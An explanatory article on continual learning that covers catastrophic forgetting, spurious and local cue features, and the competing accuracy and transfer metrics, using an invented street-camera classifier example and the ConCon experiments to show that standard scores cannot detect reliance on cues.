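# Genuine transfer and reliance on cues in continual learning: what accuracy metrics miss and how to test for it

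## Learning tasks in sequence, and what counts as a cue

In continual learning, a single model learns from data that arrive over time and change in character, with little or no access to earlier data. Suppose a city runs an image classifier on its street cameras. Every month the engineers train it on a new batch of labelled photographs, then delete most of the batch to save storage or protect privacy. They want the classifier to learn to classify the new pictures without getting worse on the old ones. Ideally, what it learns each month would also help with the other months, an effect researchers call transfer. Researchers usually measure success at these goals by accuracy, which does not reveal which features of a picture led to the right answer. The classifier may have recognised a vehicle by its shape, or by a paint colour that happened to go with that kind of vehicle that month.

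Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream of data. "Non-stationary" means that the data's distribution shifts, and "incremental" means that new knowledge adds to the old instead of overwriting it. They report that companies tend instead to retrain whole networks from scratch at intervals, despite the expense. For large language models, *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) calls full retraining for every new domain or skill prohibitive.

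### Forgetting

If the engineers continue training on only February's photographs, the classifier may soon fail on January's, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the current data, and the changes that suit February's photographs move the weights away from the values that suited January's. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting even after a small amount of training on new data. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

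Freezing all of a model's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the model from learning anything new. Most continual learning methods look for an acceptable balance between stability, the ability to keep what the model has learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Plasticity can also decline without a deliberate trade-off, because training on a long sequence of tasks can itself leave a network less able to learn.

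### Three settings

How hard the problem is depends a good deal on what the classifier must work out at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings that experimenters still use. Suppose January's batch contains cars and bikes, and February's contains buses and trams.

In the task-incremental setting, the classifier always receives the task's identity with each picture, so it only has to choose between car and bike, or between bus and tram. The engineers could avoid forgetting entirely by keeping a separate network for each month. A shared network is worth using only if it saves resources or the tasks help one another, so transfer is the main goal in this setting.

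The class-incremental setting provides no such hint. The classifier must choose among all four vehicles, so it has to tell cars from buses even though the two never appeared in the same batch.

In the domain-incremental setting, the labels stay fixed while the images change. For example, a classifier might learn to distinguish cars from bikes in January snow, then in July sun. It does not receive the month as input and does not need to infer it. Real data streams often lack clear boundaries between tasks, so some researchers study task-free versions, in which the mixture of tasks shifts gradually.

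### Methods against forgetting

Fine-tuning means continuing to train on the new task with no protection for the old ones, and it serves as the lower bound in most comparisons. *FIRE* (2026) describes three broad families of methods that protect old tasks. They constrain changes to the weights, revisit earlier data, or give tasks separate parameters.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) belongs to the first family. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

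$$\ell_{\text{total}}(\theta)=\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^{*})^{T}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{*})$$

Here θ stands for the current weights, θ* for their values at the end of the previous task, and Σ for an estimate of how much each weight matters to past tasks. EWC estimates Σ from the Fisher information, which indicates how strongly a small change in a weight would affect the loss. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses distillation, which constrains the network's responses instead of its weights. Before training on February's photographs, the engineers record how the January model responds to them, and during training they penalise changes from the recorded responses. LwF tends to work well where the inputs of different tasks have a similar structure.

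Replay is the most common way of revisiting earlier data. In experience replay (ER), engineers keep a small buffer of old photographs and mix them into each new round of training. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced dark experience replay (DER), which stores the network's raw output scores with each old picture and trains the current network to reproduce them. These scores contain more information than a label. For instance, they can show that a certain bike looked slightly like a car to the network.

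PackNet is an example of the third family, parameter isolation. It reserves a share of the weights for each task, freezes them, and trains only the remaining weights on later tasks. Later training therefore cannot alter predictions on an earlier task, but the method requires the identity of the current task.

Joint training and cumulative training also serve as reference points. Joint training uses the data from all tasks at once. Cumulative training proceeds month by month but keeps every photograph so far, like replay with an unlimited buffer. The gap between fine-tuning, the floor, and joint training, the ceiling, can be very large. Buzzega and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each and tested in the class-incremental setting. Fine-tuning ended at 19.62 per cent average accuracy and joint training at 92.20. The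 lower figure is about what a network would score if it knew only the last two classes. Researchers typically treat cumulative training as a ceiling too, but Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *Where is the Truth?*.

All these methods protect old answers regardless of the features behind them. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, describes how EWC can therefore preserve a misleading feature. If that feature kept the error low in January, the weights that detect it have high Fisher information, so the penalty keeps them from changing much.

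### Four kinds of feature

Lesort's example is a classifier for cars and bikes whose training photographs show only red cars and only white bikes. Colour and shape each separate the classes perfectly. He calls a feature discriminative for a class, within a given dataset, if it correlates much more strongly with that class than with any other class in the dataset. To sort such features, he applies this definition to the current task, the whole sequence of tasks and the test data.

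| Type of feature | Predicts the label in the task? | In the whole sequence? | In the test data? | Street-camera example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | The shape of the vehicle |
| Spurious | Yes | Yes | No | Colour, if every month's training photographs show red cars and white bikes but real traffic does not |
| Local | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Colour at the end of January, before anyone has seen February |
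| Local spurious | Yes | No | No | Colour, if later months bring white cars and red bikes |

The second and fourth rows describe the same paint and the same mistake, with different causes. A spurious feature requires a mismatch between training and test data, which here arises because someone collected unrepresentative photographs. A local spurious feature can arise even when the year's photographs, taken together, represent the city's traffic faithfully. Colour looks like an excellent guide in January because the model has only January's photographs. Lesort regards local spurious features as a problem specific to continual learning, and considers replay a good remedy because it lets the model see several months side by side.

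The row for local features reflects the limits of what can be known at the time more than it describes a fourth kind of feature. At the end of January nobody can know whether colour will keep working, and Lesort concludes that a model should learn from what it has and revise later. In the class-incremental setting, even a sensible feature can stop being sufficient. Four wheels distinguish a car from a bike until vans arrive. By the formal test, "four wheels" was then a local spurious feature of cars, although its link to cars was no accident. The category therefore includes both coincidences of sampling and sensible features that have become insufficient, and relying on the latter is a much more forgivable error.

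A cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations the model is meant for. Researchers also call it a shortcut, a spurious feature or a confounder, often interchangeably. A local cue predicts the label within one task but not across the whole sequence of tasks.

### The intended use decides

Under that definition, whether a feature counts as a cue depends largely on the situations the model is meant for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between background and label exists in nature as well as in the dataset. The water is a cue if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but if the aim is to classify them by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's shape is the distraction.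 Other cues come from the sampling alone, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

A feature may also mislead for one class and help with another. Colour is a poor guide to whether something is a car, but red becomes useful if a city later adds fire engines to its list of classes. Removing colour from every photograph would stop the classifier from relying on it to identify cars, but would also make fire engines harder to recognise.

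Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, but only 4 per cent of the 287 papers sampled relied on a causal notion. Far more considered whether a correlation generalises to new data (44 per cent) or is relevant to the task (36 per cent), and others considered whether it causes harm or whether a human would use it. Bell and Wang also found that researchers rarely specify the situations to which a model should generalise. This omission matters because no feature works under every conceivable distribution, so requiring that it do so would make all correlations spurious.

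In one of their cases, a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. The token's position indicated which hospital the X-ray came from, and therefore how common pneumonia was there. This helps predict pneumonia at those same hospitals as long as the rates hold, but it is useless at a new hospital. The token's position does not measure anything about the patient's lungs at any hospital.

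### Right reasons, in measurable terms

Researchers often say that a model should be right "for the right reasons". Experimenters can test a modest version of this standard without speculating about what goes on inside the network. A correct answer meets it if the model still gives that answer when the cue changes.

An ordinary test set cannot supply this evidence, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the article that gave shortcut learning its name, illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but so would a rule based on shape, or one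 that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When the experimenters broke the link between position and label, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had relied on position.

Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, turn the idea into a number, the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR). They take the test images that a model classifies correctly, change the cue in each one, leave everything else alone, and count the share of answers that become wrong:

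$$\text{BMR}=\frac{\text{correct answers that become wrong when the cue flips}}{\text{all correct answers before the flip}}$$

Suppose the street classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right. The engineers then digitally repaint every vehicle, turning red cars white and white bikes red, and 63 of the 90 correct answers stay correct. The other 27 become wrong, so the BMR is 27/90, or 30 per cent. The 63 answers that stayed correct did not depend on the paint.

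A model that answers "car" to every picture has a BMR of zero, since its correct answers never change, so BMR means little without the model's accuracy. Measuring it also requires an edit that changes only the cue, which is easy when the cue is paint but hard when it is, for example, the apparent sex of a face. For harder cases like this, Lee and colleagues instead use the gap in accuracy between groups of images, which is a rougher measure. BMR also covers only the cue that was edited, so a classifier that passes the repainting test may still rely on another cue, such as cycle lanes.

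The same logic separates genuine transfer from apparent transfer. Suppose a classifier first trained on January's photographs scores five points higher on February's than one that started from random weights. If the advantage persists after repainting, the classifier learned something about vehicles in January, or at least something other than paint. If the advantage disappears, the classifier only carried a colour code from one month to the next.

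### Why networks take the easy feature

In the red-and-white batch, shape and colour predict the label equally well, but networks still tend to learn colour. Geirhos and colleagues compared this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". They noted that what is easy for a network to learn depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method.

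Later work has made "easy" more precise. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features and varied both properties independently. Networks relied more on the less predictive feature when it was sufficiently more available than the other. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it. In images, object size had the same effect. A standard vision network relied on the larger of two coloured objects even when the smaller one predicted the label better, which may help explain why networks so often rely on backgrounds rather than the objects in front of them. *Low-Frequency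 Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar bias in texture images, where networks rely on a few simple low-frequency features even though the many high-frequency ones predict better.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network should move from one kind of feature to the other. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits it takes to describe it, and a running cost, the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions waste. The learner settles on the rule with the lowest total:

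$$\text{total cost}=L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

L(p) is the length of rule p, D(p) its waste per example and N the number of examples. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and a shape rule 1,100, but the colour rule wastes half a bit more on each photograph. The total, L(p) + N × D(p), is smaller for the colour rule up to 2,000 photographs and for the shape rule after that. Their experiments on coloured handwritten digits followed the predicted pattern. More data can therefore help to remove a shortcut, provided that the shortcut makes mistakes in the data, which qualifies the view of Geirhos and colleagues that larger datasets do little to help. More data can also do harm, because with enough examples a network may learn elaborate cues to where each picture came from and abandon a simpler rule that would have generalised better.

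Marty and colleagues worked with fixed datasets, so applying their formula to monthly batches is an extrapolation. But it suggests that if every car in January is red and every bike white, no number of January photographs will favour the longer shape rule, because colour already separates the two perfectly. Only photographs that break the pattern can favour the shape rule. Those may arrive in February, when most of the January photographs are gone and the new ones may have a pattern of their own.

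## How average accuracy and the transfer scores are computed

Most scores in continual learning are computed from a single table of accuracies called the evaluation matrix. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed this matrix and three scores because most earlier papers had reported only the average performance across tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also wanted to know whether learning one task helped or harmed the others.

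### The evaluation matrix

Suppose the engineers set aside test photographs for every month. After training the classifier on January, they test it on all the months, including those it has not trained on yet, and write the accuracies in the first row of a matrix R. They then train it on February and repeat the tests to fill in the second row. Each month is a task, and the entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The diagonal shows how well the classifier handles each month just after training on it. Entries below the diagonal show how well it still handles a month after training on later ones, and entries above the diagonal show how well it handles a month before training on it.

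A benchmark supplies all the test sets in advance. In a live system, the engineers could save a copy of the classifier each month and complete the rows at the end of the year.

The numbers below are invented. The classifier tells cars from bikes in three successive months. Half the vehicles in each test set are cars, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| | January test | February test | March test |
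|---|---|---|---|
| After training on January | 95 | 80 | 78 |
| After training on February | 93 | 96 | 85 |
| After training on March | 92 | 95 | 97 |

### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row, where T is the number of tasks:

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}$$

In the example, ACC is (92 + 95 + 97)/3, or 94.7. Backward transfer (BWT) compares the last row with the diagonal. It leaves out the final task, which has no later tasks to affect it:

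$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

Accuracy on January fell from 95 to 92 and on February from 96 to 95, so BWT is (−3 − 1)/2, or −2. A negative value indicates forgetting, while a positive one would mean that later months had improved accuracy on earlier ones.

BWT can look good when a model has learned little. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle, and showed each example once. Twenty separate small networks, one per task, had a BWT of zero because training one cannot alter another, but their ACC was only 0.56. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which stores old examples and blocks updates that would increase the error on them, reached an ACC of 0.86 and a BWT of +0.05. Buzzega and colleagues similarly note that methods that hold back learning on the current task can have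 a high BWT and a low final accuracy.

The two scores are linked by simple arithmetic. If LA, or learning accuracy, is the mean of the diagonal, then

$$\text{ACC}=\text{LA}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

In the example, LA is 96, and 96 − (2/3) × 2 gives 94.7 again. The equation includes no entries above the diagonal, so ACC does not depend on how well a model does on a task before training on it.

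*A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) also lists average incremental accuracy, which reflects performance throughout the task sequence. After each stage, the model's accuracy is averaged over the tasks learned so far, and the metric is the mean of those averages. In the example, the averages after the three stages are 95, 94.5 and 94.7, so the average incremental accuracy is 94.7.

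### Forward transfer before training

The 2017 version of forward transfer (FWT) uses the entries immediately above the diagonal. These are the accuracies on each task just before the model trains on it:

$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j}-\bar{b}_j\right)$$

The baseline, b̄, is the accuracy of a network with random starting weights, which is about 50 per cent for two balanced classes. FWT in the example is therefore (80 − 50 + 85 − 50)/2, or +32.5. This means that after training on earlier months, the classifier scored an average of 32.5 percentage points above the baseline on months it had not yet trained on.

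Lopez-Paz and Ranzato did not expect large FWT values when the only description of a task is an integer. A model can't infer what the second task requires from the number 2, though it might from a paragraph explaining the task. The problem is clearest when every task brings new classes. If February's batch contained buses and trams, the network's outputs for them would still have random weights in January. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) reports that this keeps FWT near zero in class-incremental learning, and measures transfer with a probe of the network's internal features instead. Buzzega and colleagues consider FWT relevant mainly to the domain-incremental setting, provided the change in the images is not too disruptive. The invented example belongs to that setting, so a score of +32.5 is possible.

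Random weights are a less natural baseline for a pretrained model. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts the model's accuracy before the sequence begins. If the street classifier had started at 75 per cent on February and March, the same matrix would give an FWT of only +7.5.

### Forward transfer against an independent model

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, use the same name for a comparison made after training. They subtract the accuracy of an independent model that has trained on the new task alone:

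$$\text{FWT}_{\text{ind}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j,j}-R_j^{\text{ind}}\right)$$

Suppose independent models score 97 on February and 98 on March. The continual learner scored 96 and 97 just after learning them, so this FWT is −1.

This definition is useful for explaining a final accuracy. Let A be the average accuracy of separate models, one per task. The first task has no predecessor, so its continual and independent models are the same. It follows from the definitions that

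$$\text{ACC}=A+\frac{T-1}{T}\left(\text{FWT}_{\text{ind}}+\text{BWT}\right)$$

In the example, A is (95 + 97 + 98)/3, or 96.7. Adding two-thirds of (−1 − 2) gives the classifier's final average accuracy, 94.7. The classifier ended two points below a set of separate models because it learned new months slightly less well and then forgot a little.

Pan and colleagues' results on six tasks of small photographs fit this account. Separate networks averaged 73.6 per cent accuracy. EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, ended at 71.6, and their own method, which constrains the network's outputs on a few stored examples, ended at 76.2. The two methods forgot about equally, with BWT scores of −2.3 and −2.6, but their FWT scores were 0.17 and 6.1, so most of the gap in final accuracy came from how well they learned new tasks.

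### Forward transfer without a baseline

Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, define FWT as the mean of all the entries above the diagonal:

$$\text{FWT}_{\text{raw}}=\frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i<j}R_{i,j}$$

For the example, this is (80 + 78 + 85)/3, or 81. The authors dropped the baseline to avoid negative values, since they wanted to combine accuracy, memory use and computation into a single score between 0 and 1. As a result, a model that guesses at random scores 50 on two-class tasks and 10 on ten-class tasks, although it has transferred nothing.

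Their own experiment divided a hundred classes of photographs into ten batches of ten new classes and compared five strategies, from fine-tuning to cumulative training. The strategies' average accuracy over all stages ranged from 0.38 to 0.72, but FWT was 0.1000 for every strategy, the score expected from guessing among ten classes.

### Why the answers differ

The same matrix gives forward transfer scores of +32.5, −1 and 81. The first compares the classifier, before it has trained on the new month, with an untrained network. The second compares the classifier with a specialist after both have trained on the new month. The third uses no baseline, and it includes the accuracy of 78 on March after training on January, which the other two leave out.

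The first two results are compatible. Because of January's training, the classifier started February at 80 per cent accuracy instead of 50. But an independent model trained only on February's photographs reached 97 per cent, so that early advantage no longer mattered by the end of the month. The +32.5 figure is relevant if the engineers care about how the classifier performs on the first day of February, while −1 is more useful for deciding whether to keep one classifier or train a new one each month.

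An FWT near zero against an independent model may also mean that there was little left to gain. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* calls this room for gain "headroom" and measures it as the improvement from ten times as much data on the new task. On one common suite of 15 language tasks, the extra data improved a small model's accuracy by only 0.02 on average, so no method could have shown much transfer. On another task, with only ten labelled examples, mixing in well-chosen data from earlier tasks raised accuracy by 0.066, about as much as doubling the number of examples. The gain shrank as the task's own data grew.

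### Forgetting and intransigence

BWT compares final accuracy with accuracy just after learning, even if the model did better at some point in between. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare it with the best earlier result instead:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T}R_{i,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

They give the example of a model whose accuracy on its first task is 0.7, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as it learns three more. Forgetting on that task is 0.3, but the loss measured by BWT is only 0.2 because BWT doesn't count the rise to 0.8. Average forgetting is always at least as large as BWT with its sign reversed. In the street-camera example the two are equal, at 2 points, because accuracy on each month peaked just after training on it.

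Accuracy can also fall because the problem gets harder. In class-incremental learning, a model that chose between two classes at first may have to choose among ten by the end. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) criticises average forgetting for not accounting for this.

Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with intransigence, the inability to learn something new. Their reference model trains on the data from all the tasks up to and including the new one:

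$$I_j=a_j^{*}-R_{j,j}$$

Here a* is the reference model's accuracy on task j. If the reference scored 98 on February and 99 on March, intransigence would be 2 points for each month. A negative value would count as positive forward transfer. The definition resembles Pan and colleagues' with the sign reversed, but the reference model was also trained on the earlier data, which usually makes it harder to beat. Chaudhry and colleagues recommend considering forgetting and intransigence together, because heavy protection of old tasks tends to reduce forgetting and increase intransigence.

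### Scores based on the learning curve

A matrix with one row per task does not show how quickly a model learned. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often and adding a row for each test, so that each column becomes a learning curve. Several later scores use such curves. Online accuracy also tracks performance during learning, by testing a model on each incoming batch before training on it.

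Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks such as hammering and closing a window. For each task, they compared the area under the continual learner's success curve with the area for a model that learned the task from scratch:

$$\text{FT}_j=\frac{\text{AUC}_j-\text{AUC}_j^{\text{scratch}}}{1-\text{AUC}_j^{\text{scratch}}}$$

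AUC is the average success rate over the training period, from 0 to 1. A learner that averages 0.70 where the from-scratch baseline averages 0.60 has a forward transfer score of 0.25, because it has gained a quarter of the possible improvement over the baseline. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that a good method should average 0.46 on their 20-task sequence, the score expected from fine-tuning on each task from the most helpful earlier one. Existing methods struggled to outperform simple baselines on forward transfer, even when they controlled forgetting well.

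The denominator makes the score unstable on easy tasks. If the from-scratch baseline averages 0.95 and the continual learner 0.80, the score is −3. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) therefore leaves out tasks on which the baseline has almost no room to improve. It also warns that methods may rank differently by forward transfer than by average success during training.

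Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, focus on the first few steps. Their learning curve area averages accuracy on each task before training and after each of its first β small batches of examples:

$$\text{LCA}_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta+1}\sum_{b=0}^{\beta}Z_b$$

Z_b is the accuracy on each task after training on b of its batches, averaged across tasks. "Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM" equates the score at β = 0 with the 2017 FWT, but unlike FWT, that score subtracts no baseline and includes the first task. For the street classifier, the score at β = 0 would be (50 + 80 + 85)/3, or 71.7, while the FWT is +32.5.

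### What recent papers report

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 score final accuracy and retention in broadly similar ways. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) uses the 2017 formulas for ACC and BWT, while *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025) reports average accuracy and average forgetting. *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (2025) adds average incremental accuracy and intransigence. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) uses learning accuracy, BWT, forgetting and intransigence.

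*Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers report forward transfer (FWT) less consistently than BWT, and lists several competing formulas for it. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses average accuracy for its main comparisons and computes BWT and FWT only in a further analysis.

The papers that report FWT define it differently. The study of small language models keeps the 2017 formula, with the model's initial accuracy as the baseline. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on detecting malicious software, averages all the entries above the diagonal, while *Can You Hear, Localize, and Segment Continually?* (2026) averages only the accuracies measured on each task just before the model trains on it. Neither subtracts a baseline. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the performance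 of "an untrained or reference model", which allows very different baselines. In the street-camera example, FWT is +32.5 if the baseline is an untrained model, but it would be −15 if the baseline were a model trained on the new month.

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, transfer scores are usually based on the area under the learning curve. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as the standard definition for the field's benchmarks, and *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) uses it. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which trains robot models that already have some ability on unfamiliar tasks, instead measures success on each task before training on it, and also tests tasks that never appear in the training sequence. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) compares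 how many passes through the data a network needs to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and a score of 1 means no transfer.

| Definition of forward transfer | Result in the example | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, minus that of an untrained network | +32.5 | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato |
| Accuracy before training, no baseline | 82.5 | *Can You Hear, Localize, and Segment Continually?* |
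| All entries above the diagonal, no baseline | 81 | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues; *FreeMOCA* |
| Accuracy after training, minus that of an independent model | −1 | Pan and colleagues |
| Area under the learning curve, relative to training from scratch | Requires more rows | Wołczyk and colleagues; *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* |

### Two learners with the same matrix

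Suppose two classifiers both produce the evaluation matrix above. One, the shape learner, recognises vehicles mainly by their form, and the other, the colour learner, relies on paint. In January nearly all the cars are red and the bikes white. Some of February's cars are orange and some of March's are maroon, so the colour learner adds colours to its rule each month. The old rule still works on most of the new vehicles, which is why the colour learner scores 80 per cent on February before training on that month. The test photographs come from the same streets and months as the training photographs and contain the same paint colours.

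None of the scores can separate these two learners. ACC, BWT, forgetting and the versions of FWT without a baseline use only the entries of R. The other versions of FWT and intransigence also use a baseline c, but c comes from an untrained network or a separately trained reference model, and the engineers can use the same one for both learners. Every score therefore has the form

$$\text{score}=f(R,c)$$

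If both learners have the same R and c, they must have the same scores. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise choosing the model with higher BWT and FWT when two models have similar ACC, but here all three scores are tied.

Learning curves add rows to R, but the accuracies in those rows come from the same test photographs. If the two learners have equal accuracies in those rows too, their curve-based scores are equal. If the accuracies differ, the engineers learn which classifier improved faster, but not which feature it used. Colour may well be quicker to learn than shape, so the colour learner could even score higher.

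To tell them apart, the engineers need different test photographs. They digitally repaint every vehicle the same grey and test both classifiers again, without any further training. After March, the shape learner scores 90, 93 and 95 on the three months, and the colour learner 52, 51 and 50. Their average accuracies were both 94.7 on the ordinary tests. On the repainted ones, they are

$$\frac{90+93+95}{3}=92.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{52+51+50}{3}=51.0$$

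The shape learner loses 2 points and the colour learner loses almost 44, which leaves the colour learner close to guessing. Measuring this requires only one repainted test set per month and the final version of each classifier. Like BMR, the measurement works only for a cue that the engineers suspect and can edit on its own. The Einstellung Rigidity Index, a diagnostic for reliance on shortcuts, also uses tests with the cue hidden.

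If the engineers kept the January and February versions, they can fill in the whole second matrix and recompute the transfer scores. These numbers are invented as well:

| Cue-removed tests | Shape learner: Jan, Feb, Mar | Colour learner: Jan, Feb, Mar |
|---|---|---|
| After training on January | 93, 77, 75 | 51, 50, 49 |
| After training on February | 91, 94, 82 | 50, 52, 51 |
| After training on March | 90, 93, 95 | 52, 51, 50 |

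An untrained network still scores 50 per cent, so the 2017 FWT is now +29.5 for the shape learner and +0.5 for the colour learner. Removing the paint almost eliminates the colour learner's head start but leaves most of the shape learner's, which therefore counts as genuine transfer, at least as far as colour is concerned.

However, BWT wrongly ranks the colour learner above the shape learner, even on the repainted photographs. The colour learner scores 0 because it had nothing to forget, while the shape learner scores −2.

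## Perfect retention with chance-level understanding: the ConCon experiments

Busch and colleagues trained real networks that behaved much like the hypothetical colour learner. Their dataset, ConCon, divides computer-generated images into three tasks, each with its own cue. A network that learned the tasks in turn with experience replay ended with an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent and no forgetting. On images where the cues no longer indicated the label, it scored 50.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

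### The images

Busch and colleagues generated the images with a modified version of CLEVR, a framework for producing artificial scenes. Each image shows four objects, and each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours. In all three tasks, an image is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube, and negative otherwise, so ConCon belongs to the domain-incremental setting.

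In task 1, every positive image also contains a blue object, and no negative image does. The cue is a metal object in task 2 and a large object in task 3. A network can therefore solve task 1 by checking for blue and ignoring shape, and solve the other two tasks the same way.

The dataset has two versions, which differ in where the cues of other tasks may appear. In the strict version they appear at random. In the disjoint version a cue appears only in the positive images of its own task, like a watermark that only one supplier of photographs uses. For task 1, the rules are as follows:

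| Version | Positive images | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A sphere, a small cube and a blue object; metal and large objects at random | No sphere-and-small-cube pair and no blue object; metal and large objects at random |
| Disjoint | A sphere, a small cube and a blue object; nothing metal or large | No sphere-and-small-cube pair; nothing blue, metal or large |

Each task has 9,000 images, half of them positive, split into 6,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. The two versions have three tasks each, and another 9,000 unconfounded images bring the total to 63,000. In the unconfounded set, only the true rule determines the label. Blue, metal and large objects still appear, but in both positive and negative images, so this set serves as a cue-removed test.

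Busch and colleagues first checked that a network could learn the true rule. ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 97.0 per cent accuracy when they trained it on unconfounded images.

### Which rules solve the tasks

A little logic shows why the two versions differ. Let g mean "the image contains a sphere and a small cube", let c₁, c₂ and c₃ stand for the three cues, and let r be the rule that a network has learned. Suppose that r makes no mistakes on task t of the strict version. Every positive image there satisfies both g and the cue, so r must accept all such images. Every negative image satisfies neither, so r must reject all of those. Images with the cue but without the right shapes never occur in the task, and neither do images with the right shapes but without the cue, so r may classify them either way. In symbols,

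$$g\wedge c_t\;\le\; r\;\le\; g\vee c_t$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and x ≤ y means that y is true whenever x is. The true rule, r = g, satisfies this condition. So does the cue alone, r = c_t.

To solve all three strict tasks, r must meet three such conditions at once. It must accept an image with the right shapes if any cue is present, because the image could then be a positive example in that cue's task. It must reject an image without the right shapes if any cue is missing, because the image could then be a negative example in the missing cue's task. Together these requirements give

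$$g\wedge(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)\;\le\; r\;\le\; g\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3)$$

The rule "blue or metal or large" breaks the upper limit because it would accept legitimate negative examples in task 1, such as an image with a metal cylinder, no sphere and nothing blue.

The disjoint version is more permissive. Its positive images contain exactly one cue and its negative images none, so the combined condition is

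$$g\wedge(\text{exactly one cue})\;\le\; r\;\le\; g\vee(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)$$

Now the rule "blue or metal or large" fits all three tasks without mentioning spheres or cubes. A network can learn it gradually, starting with "blue" in task 1, extending this to "blue or metal" in task 2, and adding "large" in task 3. At each stage, "any cue seen so far" is correct for every task so far, so the network never has to abandon anything it learned. Busch and colleagues state the narrower single-task condition for both versions, but it is exact only for the strict one. Taken literally, it would rule out the any-cue rule in the disjoint version, even though their combined condition allows that rule.

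If we also assume that every possible image contains at least one cue and none contains all three, g is the only rule that solves all the strict tasks, because the lower and upper limits both reduce to g. ConCon meets neither assumption, since an image of four small red rubber objects contains no cue and an image with a large blue metal sphere contains all three. The rule "the right shapes, or all three cues together" therefore also solves every strict task. If colour, material and size vary independently, about a third of the unconfounded negative images contain all three cues, so a network using this rule would score roughly 82 per cent on the unconfounded test. But any alternative to g in the strict version has to include g and add something to it, and Busch and colleagues argue that a learner would probably find g because it is simpler.

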